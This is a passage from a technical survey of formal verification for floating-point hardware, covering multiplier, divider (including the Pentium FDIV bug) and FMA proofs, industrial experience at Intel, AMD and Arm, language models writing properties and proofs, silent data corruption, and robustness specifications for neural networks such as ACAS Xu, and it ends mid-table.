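The Boolean formulas for $s$ and $c$ become more complicated at every level of the tree, but $s + 2c$ always equals $x + y + z$. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (Manjrekar, 2025) describes a tool at Arm that uses this identity inside the theorem prover ACL2. The tool starts from the final addition, finds matching pairs of $s$ and $2c$, and replaces each pair with $x + y + z$. It repeats this level by level until only the partial products remain. If the result is their sum, the tree is correct. For trees that multiply two 64-bit numbers, the proof takes less than a second. ACL2 has also checked a proof that the tool is sound.

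Manjrekar's tool covers only the tree, so an engineer still has to prove that the partial products add up to $a \times b$. It also fails on expressions it can't parse. Mertcan Temel's VeSCMul, another rewriting tool for ACL2, proves many kinds of multiplier correct from inputs to output, but according to Manjrekar, VeSCMul doesn't support the functions that Arm's translated models use.

Pouarz and Agrawal found a way to make equivalence checking work for Booth multipliers. They proved the circuit correct for all $b$ when only the two lowest bits of $a$ can be non-zero, and then allowed one more bit at a time. Let $a'$ be $a$ with its highest permitted bit, $a_N$, set to 0. If the circuit already handles $a'$ correctly, it is enough to show that

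$$\text{Booth}(a, b) = a_N 2^N b + \text{Booth}(a', b).$$

The checker compares the multiplier with a copy of itself whose input differs by one bit, so most internal values match. Verifying the binary64 multiplier took 99 such comparisons and about four hours in total. The multiplier's irregular adder tree initially made the comparisons too slow, so the engineers separately proved that the tree was equivalent to a series of plain additions and used those instead.

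They then had to check the rounding, the exponents and the special values. Since the multipliers in the two models were now known to agree, they fed the product from one model into both, so the solver could treat it as a given number and never had to multiply.

### Division

Fast dividers often use an algorithm called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. Each step of the radix-4 version produces one base-4 digit of the quotient, or two bits. The digits range from −2 to 2 instead of from 0 to 3.

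Scale the numerator $N$ and the divisor $D$ so that both lie between 1 and 2, and start with the remainder $P_0 = N/4$. Each step chooses a digit $q_k$ and computes

$$P_{k+1} = 4P_k - q_k D.$$

The invariant is

$$|P_k| \leq \tfrac{2}{3} D.$$

It holds at the start because $N/4$ is below $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac23 D$ is at least $\tfrac23$. After $n$ steps, the recurrence gives

$$\frac{N}{D} = q_0 + \frac{q_1}{4} + \dots + \frac{q_{n-1}}{4^{n-1}} + \frac{P_n}{4^{n-1} D}.$$

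As long as the invariant holds, the last term is at most $\tfrac23 \cdot 4^{-(n-1)}$ in size, so the digits converge to the correct quotient. The proof therefore comes down to showing that each step chooses a digit that keeps the next remainder within the limit. That requires

$$\left(q - \tfrac23\right) D \;\leq\; 4P \;\leq\; \left(q + \tfrac23\right) D.$$

| Digit $q$ | Permitted range of $4P/D$ |
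|---|---|
| −2 | −8/3 to −4/3 |
| −1 | −5/3 to −1/3 |
| 0 | −2/3 to 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 to 5/3 |
| 2 | 4/3 to 8/3 |

The invariant keeps $4P/D$ between −8/3 and 8/3, and the five ranges cover that whole interval, so a suitable digit always exists. Where ranges overlap, either digit works. For example, dividing $N = 1.75$ by $D = 1.25$ gives 1.4. At the first step $4P/D$ is also 1.4, so the digit can be 1 or 2. Choosing 1 leaves a remainder of 0.5, and the next digit can be 2. Choosing 2 leaves −0.75, and the next digit must be −2. Both choices give the same partial quotient, since $1 + \tfrac24 = 2 - \tfrac24 = 1.5$, and the same remainder, −0.5.

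Because of the overlaps, the circuit can choose digits from rough values of $4P$ and $D$. Intel's 1993 Pentium looked up each digit in a table of 2048 cells, using four bits of the divisor after the binary point and seven bits of $4P$, three of them after the point. It stored the remainder as two numbers, a sum word and a carry word, to avoid a slow addition at every step. To find the cell, it truncated both words and added them, so the lookup value could be up to $\tfrac14$ below the true $4P$.

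Five of the cells held 0 instead of 2. One of them was used when $D$ was between 23/16 and 24/16 and the lookup value was 3.875. If $D$ is just below 1.5 and $4P$ is 3.9, the next remainder must be at most about 1. The digit 2 gives $3.9 - 3 = 0.9$, which is within the limit, but the digit 0 leaves 3.9. Later digits cannot make up for such a mistake, contrary to a popular belief that Edelman (1997) corrects in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*. Together they can add at most $\tfrac24 + \tfrac2{16} + \dots = \tfrac23$ of a unit in the current digit's place, and here 2.6 units are missing.

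The best-known failing division is 4195835/3145727. The scaled divisor is just below 1.5, so it falls in the column described above.

| | Quotient |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449 |
| Faulty Pentium | 1.333739069 |

Multiplying the faulty quotient by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. With the dividend and divisor scaled to lie between 1 and 2, the quotient's error is about $4.07 \times 10^{-5}$, or $\tfrac83 \cdot 4^{-8}$. A 0 in the ninth digit can cause an error of at most this size, so the later digits corrected almost none of it. Edelman proves that the first eight digits are always right, which limits the error for scaled numbers to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

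Division rarely reaches the five bad cells out of 2048, which would have caused constant errors if every cell were equally likely. Edelman shows that the remainder can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, which is itself hard to reach. He also gives a new proof of Coe and Tang's result that a divisor can trigger the error only if bits 5 to 10 after its binary point are all 1. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the error rate at one in 9 billion random binary64 divisions.

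Intel's own tests found the Pentium's division error in May 1994, and the mathematician Thomas Nicely found it that October while computing reciprocals of primes. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed floating-point units, then worked out the chip's division algorithm from a list of wrong quotients. As *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (1994) explains, the rarity of the errors was one clue, because it suggested that the chip stored the remainder as a sum and a carry. In December Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, a recall that cost it 475 million dollars.

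Intel attributed the bug to a script that left out five entries when copying the table into the hardware. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip under a microscope, instead finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that matches a mathematical mistake. Because the lookup value can be too low, some boundaries between digits have to move down by 1/8. The upper edge of the region for the digit 2 has to stay where it is, but Intel's table moved it down too. Intel corrected the chip by putting a 2 in every unused cell above that edge, which also made the circuit about a third smaller.

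A proof of the invariant must show, for every cell, either that its digit satisfies the inequality for all remainders and divisors that lead there, or that no division can reach it. Edelman quotes Pratt's point that designers will not write a test for an entry they believe is unreachable. A proof would require them to justify that belief. Edelman also notes that the Pentium's table has other cells that no division reaches, and that a checker that does not account for them could reject a correct table.

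Even if the table is correct, the rest of the divider must still be proved. Russinoff reports that comparing Arm's divider directly with a general C++ model was useless. Pouarz and Agrawal made such a comparison work by adding intermediate checkpoints. Their C++ model used ordinary long division, whereas the circuit used signed digits, so the remainders differed at every step. The circuit's designer explained how to convert one remainder into the other, and the checker then proved each step separately, assuming that the values before it matched. The method worked for binary32 and for normal binary64 numbers, but Pouarz and Agrawal were still working on binary64 subnormals.

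Square roots raise a problem of specification, because ACL2 has rational numbers but no irrational ones. For AMD's K7 processor, Russinoff, in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, stated the theorem without mentioning the root itself. If $\ell$ and $h$ are non-negative rationals with $\ell^2 \leq b \leq h^2$, then the computed root $w$ of $b$ satisfies

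$$\text{round}(\ell) \leq w \leq \text{round}(h).$$

If $\sqrt b$ is irrational, $\ell$ and $h$ can be so close to it that both round to the same number, which must then be $w$.

### Fused multiply-add

Because an FMA unit rounds $a \times b + c$ only once, its adder receives the unrounded product, which has 106 bits in binary64. The proof has to cover a multiplier and a variable-length shift, and also cases where the product and $c$ cancel almost all of each other's digits before rounding.

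Pouarz and Agrawal reused their multiplier proof and again fed one product into both models. For binary32, they also sorted each of the three operands into the same groups as for addition, which gave 27 combinations. Most combinations took minutes to prove, and the slowest took 5.5 hours. They had not yet completed the proof for binary64.

Their approach also leaves a gap in the argument, because it defines a correct result as whatever the C++ model computes. Arm had used and tested that model for years, but nobody had proved it correct. Russinoff raises this objection to equivalence checking in general.

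AMD's older method avoids the problem by translating the Verilog code directly into ACL2 and proving the translation correct. The translated code is at least as long as the original, which makes the proofs unwieldy. Arm therefore splits the work into two steps, with a model between the circuit and the specification. Engineers write this model by hand in Restricted Algorithmic C (RAC), a small subset of C++. It follows the same algorithm as the circuit and computes the same important intermediate values, but leaves out incidental detail. For the Arm unit that Russinoff describes, the model was about 85 percent shorter than the Verilog.

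1. A program translates the RAC model into ACL2, where engineers prove that it rounds correctly and handles exceptions as the Arm specification requires.
2. A commercial equivalence checker proves that the Verilog design and the RAC model return the same outputs for all inputs.

The ACL2 proof relies on the specification, the prover and the translator from RAC. The equivalence check relies on the commercial checker and on the engineer's description of which inputs and outputs correspond and how many clock cycles each operation takes. The translator and the checker must also interpret the C++ code the same way. If they handled a shift differently, for example, the proof and the equivalence check could both succeed, but for slightly different models.

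Engineers must judge how closely the model should follow the circuit. Manjrekar notes that a more abstract model makes the ACL2 proof easier but the equivalence check harder. His tool automates proofs about adder trees, so engineers can copy the circuit's tree into the model almost line by line, which keeps the equivalence check fast.

### Control logic

A unit with correct arithmetic can still fail if instructions arrive at the wrong time. *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (Seidel, 2011) describes an AMD multiplier that saves space by reusing a smaller array. An 80-bit multiplication passes through the array three times, and no other multiplication may start in the meantime. Results can also collide at the output. For example, a five-cycle multiplication that starts in cycle 0 and a two-cycle multiplication that starts in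 cycle 3 both deliver their results in cycle 4.

A separate scheduler has to prevent both conflicts. Seidel proved in ACL2 that the multiplier is correct if no conflicting instruction arrives, and used a model checker from Jasper Design Automation to prove that the scheduler never sends one. The multiplier proof relies on this guarantee, and both proofs refer to the same Verilog signals.

Each tool suits the part it was used to verify. The scheduler does little arithmetic but can be in a great many states. A model checker explores these automatically, whereas in ACL2 a person would have to find an invariant that holds in every reachable state. Seidel had to find such an invariant for the part of the multiplier's control logic that switches off the clock in idle circuitry to save power. Model checking still took manual work, mainly to remove logic that did not affect the scheduler's properties.

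### Solvers and Lean in one design

In July 2026 Zhao published proofs for the floating-point operations of ARCH, a hardware description language intended for language models to write. The proofs cover binary32 and BF16, a 16-bit format with the same exponent range as binary32 but only 8 significant bits. Zhao writes one description of each operation, and a program generates three versions of it: hardware code in SystemVerilog, formulas for SMT solvers, and definitions for Lean.

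Solvers proved the operations that they could finish, and Lean proofs cover binary32 multiplication and FMA.

| Operation | Method | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| binary32 comparison, addition, subtraction | SMT solver | Correct for all $2^{64}$ pairs |
| BF16 comparison, addition, subtraction, multiplication | SMT solver | Correct for all $2^{32}$ pairs |
| Conversion between binary32 and BF16 | SMT solver | Correct for all inputs |
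| Conversion from binary32 to integers | SMT solver | Correct for results within range |
| binary32 multiplication | Lean | Correctly rounded |
| binary32 FMA | Lean | Correctly rounded |
| BF16 FMA | Separate machine-checked result | Equal to a binary32 FMA rounded to BF16 |

Zhao argues that, for binary32 addition, the width of the circuit matters more than the number of input pairs. The adder works on numbers of about 56 bits and contains no multiplier, so the formula stays manageable even though it covers $2^{64}$ pairs.

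The Lean proofs treat each bit pattern as an integer with a sign and an exponent. Multiplying two significands is then a single integer multiplication, and the prover can apply the usual laws of algebra without handling individual bits.

Zhao wrote two FMA designs. One keeps every bit of the sum in a 470-bit field and rounds once at the end. This makes it easy to reason about, but it reached only 160 MHz in Zhao's tests, and pipelining it did not make it faster. The other uses 98 bits. It shifts the smaller term to the right and replaces the bits shifted out with a single "sticky" bit, which is 1 if any of them was 1. This is enough to tell which side of a midpoint the exact result lies on. With seven pipeline stages, this design reaches 268 MHz.

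A Lean proof shows that the two designs return the same bits for all $2^{96}$ inputs. Both designs contain the same product, so the proof doesn't require working out the product's bits. The hardest case is subtracting from an exact power of two. The result has one fewer digit before the cut-off, as in $1000 - 1 = 999$, so the rounding position moves one place closer to the sticky bit. Zhao handles this case with a separate argument that bounds the size of the smaller term.

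The BF16 FMA rounds twice, first to binary32 and then to BF16, so it is not correctly rounded. For $7 \times 37 - 2^{-20}$, the exact result is just below 259, and the nearest BF16 number is 258. Rounding to binary32 first gives exactly 259, halfway between 258 and 260, and the tie goes to 260. Zhao chose this behaviour to follow the common practice of accumulating BF16 products in binary32. Zhao withdrew a claim in an earlier version of the work that the double rounding was harmless.

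The proofs for arithmetic cover only rounding to nearest, and the hardware doesn't compute the IEEE 754 exception flags. For conversions to integers, only directed simulation checks NaN and out-of-range results.

Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, interprets the SystemVerilog hardware code independently, and a solver proves that the SMT formulas match this interpretation for all 24 operations. The FMA proof took 510 cases, one for each possible alignment. There is no similar proof that the Lean definitions match the hardware code. An audit regenerated them from the source and obtained identical files, which shows that the proofs concern the current design but doesn't rule out an error in the generator.

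The Lean proofs also rely on more than Lean's small core. For some steps, an outside SAT solver produces a certificate and a verified program checks it. That program runs as compiled code, so Lean's compiler must also be correct. The specification is short enough to check by reading. It consists of three definitions: the value of a bit pattern, the exact value of $a \times b + c$, and the nearest representable number.

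Multiplication is a basic operation in Zhao's hardware description, and the synthesis tool chooses the gates for it, so the Lean proofs don't cover Booth recoding or an adder tree. A chip maker that designs these parts by hand would still need to prove them correct separately, for example with Manjrekar's or Temel's rewriting tool.

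## What have hardware proofs cost and found, and what do they leave open?

Intel spent about twenty person-years proving the execution cluster of its Core i7 processor correct, and three bugs still reached the first chips, fewer than in any other part of the design. At Arm, the proof for a single arithmetic operation, such as addition or division, took between two days and two months. Language models can now write some of the properties and proofs, but nobody seems to have measured how much work this saves. A finished proof doesn't cover behaviour the specification leaves open, or defects in the manufactured chip. Google estimates that about one chip in a thousand in its data centres can silently corrupt data.

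### Intel's Core i7

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel made formal verification the main check on the Core i7's execution cluster. This is the part of a core that carries out microinstructions, the simpler steps into which a processor breaks each program instruction. The Core i7's cluster handles more than 2,700 different microinstructions, including all the floating-point ones.

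Engineers usually check a design with coverage-driven testing. They list the situations that might cause trouble and simulate the design on random inputs until nearly all of those situations have occurred. But simulation is slow. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles per second, whereas the finished chip runs at 2.66 billion. All of Intel's simulation before manufacture, on a large server farm, amounted to at most a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

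Intel dropped coverage-driven testing entirely for the execution cluster but kept some simulation for early design work. Five to eight people at a time used symbolic simulation to prove the microinstructions correct. This was about the size of a normal testing team for a cluster, or slightly larger.

The proofs apply to the register-transfer level (RTL) description, the hardware code from which software generates the gates. Engineers change this code constantly. Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, describes an Intel design of 3.5 million lines, of which 250,000 changed in one week. The Core i7 team therefore reran some of its proofs every night and all of them every week. This took a fraction of the computing time that simulation would have needed.

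The invariant for the control logic needed roughly 800 parts, mainly because the design saves power by switching off the clock in idle circuits. A circuit without a clock signal keeps its old contents, so the proof has to account for what might still be there.

Kaivola and colleagues list five bugs that the proofs missed:

| Bug | Where it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when storing negative infinity | First chips | The specification left this case open |
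| A setting for one thread overwrote the other thread's | First chips | The proof was not yet done |
| Wrong type of memory fault reported | First chips | The agreed protocol between two clusters was wrong |
| Precision flag wrongly raised on some underflows | Full-chip simulation | The design and the specification both copied an outdated rule |
| Reading a constant corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Full-chip simulation | The proof was not yet done |

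They attribute three of the misses to an incorrect specification, two to work that was running late, and none to a flaw in the proof method.

This is good evidence that proof can replace most testing of an execution cluster, but weaker evidence that proof finds more bugs than testing. Kaivola and colleagues compare their cluster with other parts of the same chip, which pose different problems, and they don't say how many bugs escaped from those parts. They also had reusable code and years of experience from earlier processors. Symbolic simulation suits execution units particularly well, because data pass through them in a fixed number of steps.

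Their case for replacing testing with proofs, rather than doing both, is partly economic. If thorough testing comes first, it finds most of the bugs, and the proofs look expensive for the few that remain. Proving only some aspects of a design doesn't save much testing either, because testers can't drop the proved items from their list of situations to test. They hope that hitting every situation on the list will also hit ones that nobody listed.

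Intel has since made such proofs routine. By 2015 they covered more than 3,000 microinstructions, according to Seger, and a 2021 design had more than 5,000. Seger also warns that the tools' capacity is growing more slowly than the designs, and that proofs that follow a circuit's internal structure break easily when that structure changes.

### AMD and Arm

Seidel's proof of an AMD multiplier needed 8,500 new theorems and definitions, in about 250,000 lines of Lisp code, and the theorem prover ACL2 takes about 11 hours to check them on one machine. Adapting the proof took several days for a small design change, and a few months when the designers added another level of logic for switching off clocks. AMD later used two variants of the multiplier in another processor core, and verifying those took much less work than verifying the original.

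The proof also improved the design. It showed that a rounding circuit depended on one fewer bit than the designers had assumed, so they could remove a row of small adders. Seidel counts at least four such improvements.

Pouarz and Agrawal report how long each proof for Arm's processors took to develop and run. The running times are for many computers working in parallel, except for binary32 addition.

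| Operation | Development | Run time, binary32 | Run time, binary64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 days | 40 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Multiplication | 2 months | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Division | 2 months | 2 hours | 20 hours (normal numbers only) |
| Fused multiply-add | 1 month | 5.5 hours | Unfinished |
| Square root | 2 months | 16 hours | Unfinished |

The development times add up to about seven months, including the time an engineer new to the design needed to understand it. Pouarz and Agrawal expect work on a derivative design to go much faster. The proofs also let Arm stop simulating 16-bit operations on every possible input, which takes 150 days of processor time for an operation with two operands.

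None of these three papers gives the number of floating-point bugs that the proofs found. Pouarz and Agrawal mention only "a few issues", and those were in a branch predictor, the circuit that predicts which way a program will go next. Chip makers evidently find the proofs worth their cost, but the published record doesn't show how many bugs the proofs caught that testing would have missed.

### Language models as property writers

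Writing properties takes up much of the human work, so researchers have tried having language models do it. *Formal that "Floats" High*, a December 2025 paper by three engineers at Infineon, tests this on a binary32 adder, using only normal numbers as inputs.

The engineers first proved the adder correct with properties that they had written themselves. They divided the proof into two lemmas:

1. Given the same inputs, the adder and the reference design produce the same aligned significands.
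2. Given the same aligned significands, the two designs produce the same result after addition, normalization and rounding.

The first lemma initially failed and exposed two faults in the adder. When the exponents were equal, the adder didn't compare the significands to find the larger operand, and in some subtractions it inverted a significand when it shouldn't have. The second lemma also failed, largely because the property had allowed the two designs to receive different exponents, so the engineers corrected the property. They then deliberately inserted eight faults into the adder, such as a wrong rounding rule, and the properties caught all of them.

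Four language models then wrote properties for the same adder, and people helped correct the properties that failed. The last column shows coverage, which is the verification tool's estimate of how much of the design the corrected properties check.

| Author | First attempt with reference design | After correction | Coverage without reference design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2 properties, none failed | – | – |
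| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 properties, 1 failed | 6 properties | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 9 properties, 6 failed | 6 properties | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 properties, 4 failed | 6 properties | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 15 properties, 1 failed | 3 properties | 92% |

With the reference design, every author reached the same coverage, 98.4 percent. The reference made the task easier because it already defines the correct result. GPT-5's three final properties only require the two designs to agree on the sign, the exponent and the significand. Without a reference, the models had to specify what a correct adder does, and coverage fell. Even GPT-5 needed 21 properties and human corrections to reach 92 percent.

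In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by giving six language models the written specifications of 83 open-source designs and asking for assertions, which are properties that verification tools can check. They also made 20 versions of each design with one bug each. Up to 95 percent of the best models' output was syntactically valid, and most of the assertions held for the correct design. But in a typical run, the best model's assertions caught only 11.7 percent of the bugs. Merging the assertions from three runs raised the best result to 18.5 percent.

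A true assertion may be useless for finding bugs, for instance if it only checks that two signals have the same width. Giving the models a faulty version of the hardware code alongside the specification helped them target the bug on some designs. On some of the larger designs it made the results much worse, probably because the models treated the faulty behaviour as intended. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

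### Language models as proof writers

It is easier to trust language models to write proofs than to write the properties to be proved. A theorem prover checks every step, so a bad proof attempt wastes time but doesn't establish a false theorem. If the property itself is wrong, a design can pass every check and still contain a bug.

*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a theorem that relates a multicore processor, which reorders instructions for speed, to a simpler model that executes them in order. Language-model agents wrote most of the proof scripts for the theorem prover Rocq. They could change invariants and auxiliary lemmas freely, since these don't affect what the final theorem means, but people had to approve changes to the agreed design or the specification. In one task, people reviewed about 500 lines of definitions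 that an agent had generated. The agents also found that the specification of the reordering core allowed behaviour that the simpler model ruled out, and they proposed a correct fix.

Other projects use the theorem prover Lean. *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates existing hardware code into Lean and asks a language model for intermediate lemmas. Lean must verify each lemma before the proof can use it. *CircuitProver* (2026) combines agents with a library of reusable proofs about circuits. *LARK* (2026) proves theorems about GPU programs, but these exclude floating-point behaviour, which it tests numerically within a tolerance.

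People clearly write less of the proof in projects that use language models, but this doesn't show how much the total working time has fallen. Measuring that would require verifying the same unit with and without language models and counting the hours people work, including time spent reviewing specifications. No such comparison seems to exist for a floating-point unit. The Infineon paper reports the number of properties and the solver's running time, but not how long people spent on corrections.

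### Data leaks in unspecified results

Specifications often leave part of a result unspecified. For example, an 8-bit operation may use only the lower half of a 16-bit output, so the designer can let the upper half take whatever value is easiest to produce. A correctness proof does not cover the upper half, because any value there is acceptable.

In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secret data from a processor's internal workings. Intel's engineers then began to ask what unspecified outputs might contain. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, describe a check for leaks between microinstructions. It requires that for every microinstruction $u$ there is some function $f_u$ with

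$$\text{result} = f_u(\text{source data})$$

in every run. In other words, two runs with the same source data must give the same result, regardless of what the cluster computed before. Nobody has to say what $f_u$ is, so the check also works where the specification is silent.

Symbolic simulation makes this easy to test because each input variable is named after the signal and time it came from. After the simulation, a program lists the variables in the formula for each output bit. If the list contains anything other than the source data, the output may depend on something left over from an earlier operation. An engineer then has to trace where the data came from, because the simulation also covers states that the real circuit never reaches and can therefore produce false alarms.

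The leaks that Bar Kama and Kaivola found were typically caused by clocks that switch off to save power. Suppose a 16-bit operation leaves the hexadecimal byte 21 in the upper half of a register. An 8-bit operation follows, and the clock for the upper half stays off. The second operation correctly returns B3 in the lower half, but the full output is 21B3, where 21 is left over from someone else's data.

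The engineers examined about 2,000 microinstructions, of which 10.6 percent had at least partly unspecified results. Most of these were harmless. The check failed for 2.2 percent of the total, or about 44 microinstructions, and revealed several ways of leaking data that nobody at Intel had known about. The engineers reproduced the leaks in ordinary simulation. The study took about two months because it reused the existing proof infrastructure.

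Intel dealt with the leaks before the final product, and Bar Kama and Kaivola say users were never exposed to a security violation. The most thorough fix is to specify the undefined part of the result, for example as zeros, and prove that too. Another fix is to ensure the processor's internal programs never use the operation in a way an attacker could exploit, but a later change to those programs could undo this protection.

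The earlier proofs were correct because they did not cover the unspecified bits. The new check covers the values that a microinstruction returns but not how long the microinstruction takes, and Spectre and Meltdown both rely heavily on timing.

### Assumptions about the rest of the chip

Each Core i7 proof also depends on conditions outside the circuit it covers. In simplified form, Kaivola and colleagues proved for every microinstruction that

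$$D \wedge D_E \wedge D_I \;\Rightarrow\; \text{result} = \text{spec}(\text{source data}).$$

Here $D$ holds the basic conditions for the microinstruction to run, $D_E$ describes the signals arriving from the rest of the chip, and $D_I$ describes the internal state of the cluster. The team proved $D_I$ separately with its 800-part invariant, which relied on further assumptions about the signals entering the cluster.

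If $D_E$ is too strict, the proof misses situations that occur on the real chip. In the extreme case, where the assumptions contradict each other, the implication holds for any circuit. To guard against this, the team automatically turned every external assumption into a small monitor and ran the monitors during simulations of the whole chip. The monitors detected when normal operation violated an assumption, which led to many corrections. But this method can't prove the assumptions, because the simulations cover only a tiny part of what the chip can do.

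The proof also relies on the tools, including the program that translates the RTL into a model for the simulator. Intel runs further automatic checks before manufacture, and Seger reports that these include checking every design's transistor schematics for equivalence with its RTL. An error in one of these tools could still hide a bug, but there is no large unchecked step between the RTL and the final drawings.

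### Defective chips

Even a perfect design doesn't guarantee a working chip. Chip makers have established defences against radiation, but manufacturing defects have turned out to be a bigger problem. Harrison considered physical faults rare and well under control, but in 2021 Google engineers drew attention to these defects in *Cores that don't count*, and Meta engineers published their own account the same year.

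Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, give newer figures from Google's data centres. About 5,000 chips per million have a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, while the industry expects at most 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, where a program finishes normally but with a wrong result.

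The rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 chips per million across eleven types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better. These figures are lower bounds, because Google can count only the chips that its tests expose. They exclude design bugs, so they cover only faults that a proof about the RTL can't detect.

A defective chip usually gives correct results. In Google's tests, the typical defective processor produced about one wrong output per 50 days of checking, or 820,000 per billion hours. At the estimated defect rate of one in 1,000, a fleet of 100,000 chips would include 100 defective ones, which together would produce about two wrong results a day. Defective machine-learning chips failed at a similar rate during training.

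Tests before deployment can miss most defective machines. For one widely used type of server, Mitra and colleagues report that a few days of testing after installation found only 12 percent of the defective machines. Google found the rest once they were in service, including 10 percent that it found only through checks built into application software. Some chips also deteriorate after leaving the factory. Of the suspect chips that Google sent back for analysis, 29 percent failed tests that they had previously passed, and for another 36 percent the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the fault.

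Meta's figures are similar. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found silent corruption in about one machine in 1,000, and adds that operators of a large AI training run should expect such an event every one to two weeks.

Silently corrupted values usually look like ordinary numbers. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to simulate permanent faults in the gates of a data-centre GPU. Only about 1 percent of the silent corruptions produced an infinity or a NaN, so a program that checks only for those values would miss nearly all the corruptions.

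Arithmetic checks can catch more. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes the use of checksums in matrix operations. For a product $C = AB$, let $e$ be a column of ones, so that $e^{T}C$ is the row of column sums of $C$. Then

$$e^{T}C = (e^{T}A)\,B.$$

For large matrices, computing both sides takes far less work than the multiplication, and a single wrong entry in $C$ makes them differ. But in floating-point arithmetic, the two sides usually differ slightly even on a chip that works correctly, because the two calculations round at different points. The check therefore needs a tolerance, and it will miss any corruption smaller than the tolerance.

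## Which properties of a neural network can be specified?

IEEE 754 defines the correct sum of two numbers, but no standard defines the correct output of a trained network, so researchers specify parts of the behaviour they want. The most common specification is local robustness, which requires a network to give the same class when an input changes slightly. Others require an output to stay within a range or to rise or fall with an input, or require a controller to keep a vehicle in a safe state. These properties are precise enough to prove, but most cover a tiny share of the possible inputs or depend on a second model that nobody has proved correct. Even for ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with an unusually complete reference, proofs about single decisions did not rule out collisions.

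### Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$\text{for every } x', \text{ if } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon, \text{ then } \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x).$$

For networks that return numbers instead of classes, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the outputs may differ by at most a small constant $\delta$.

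A local robustness theorem covers every $x'$ in a box around $x$, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted class is correct, since a network that labels every image "dog" is locally robust everywhere.

The box is also small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each value move by one level. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in the yearly verification contest that uses this radius. The box then contains at most $3^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{1466}$, which is this fraction of all possible images:

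$$\left(\tfrac{3}{256}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-5932}.$$

Proving robustness around 50,000 different images would raise the fraction only to about $10^{-5928}$.

This measure is harsh, because nearly all possible images are noise. But even a second photograph of the same dog almost certainly lies outside the box, since a small camera movement or change in the light alters many values by more than one level. The theorem protects against slight tampering with a known image but provides much less assurance about new images.

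The right radius also varies from input to input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on an early verifier for ReLU networks, tested five arbitrary inputs to one network. Three were robust at a radius of 0.1. The other two were not robust at 0.05 but were at 0.025.

Global robustness does not depend on a chosen input. It requires that for any two inputs within $\delta$ of each other, each output differs by at most $\varepsilon$. A verifier has to reason about two copies of the network over the whole input space, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks. Requiring every such pair of inputs to get the same class would be too strict, because a network that uses more than one class has to switch between them somewhere. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a compromise that allows the class to change only for inputs close to a boundary between classes.

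Two-network properties can also compare a network with a compressed version of itself. The specification requires both networks to give similar scores, or the same top few classes, for the same input. As in hardware equivalence checking, the original is assumed to be correct, so a compressed network that reproduces its faults still meets the specification.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Once a second it gives the aircraft one of five advisories about another aircraft: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its designers computed a score for each advisory in many situations and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing the table with neural networks that need less than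 3 megabytes.

There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network runs. That network receives five numbers: the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the angle $\theta$ to the intruder measured from the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's, and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

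The table gave these networks a stated right answer for situations across the whole operating range, which most networks lack. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) measures a network's quality by running it on every state in the table and comparing the scores. This comparison leaves out the points between the table's entries. Not every difference is a fault, since in that paper's simulations the network had a lower risk of near collision than the table it approximated.

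Katz and colleagues checked ten properties that apply to continuous ranges of inputs. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the ownship. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, its precondition is

$$1500 \leq \rho \leq 1800, \quad |\theta| \leq 0.06, \quad \psi \geq 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \geq 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \geq 960.$$

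The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

| Property | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
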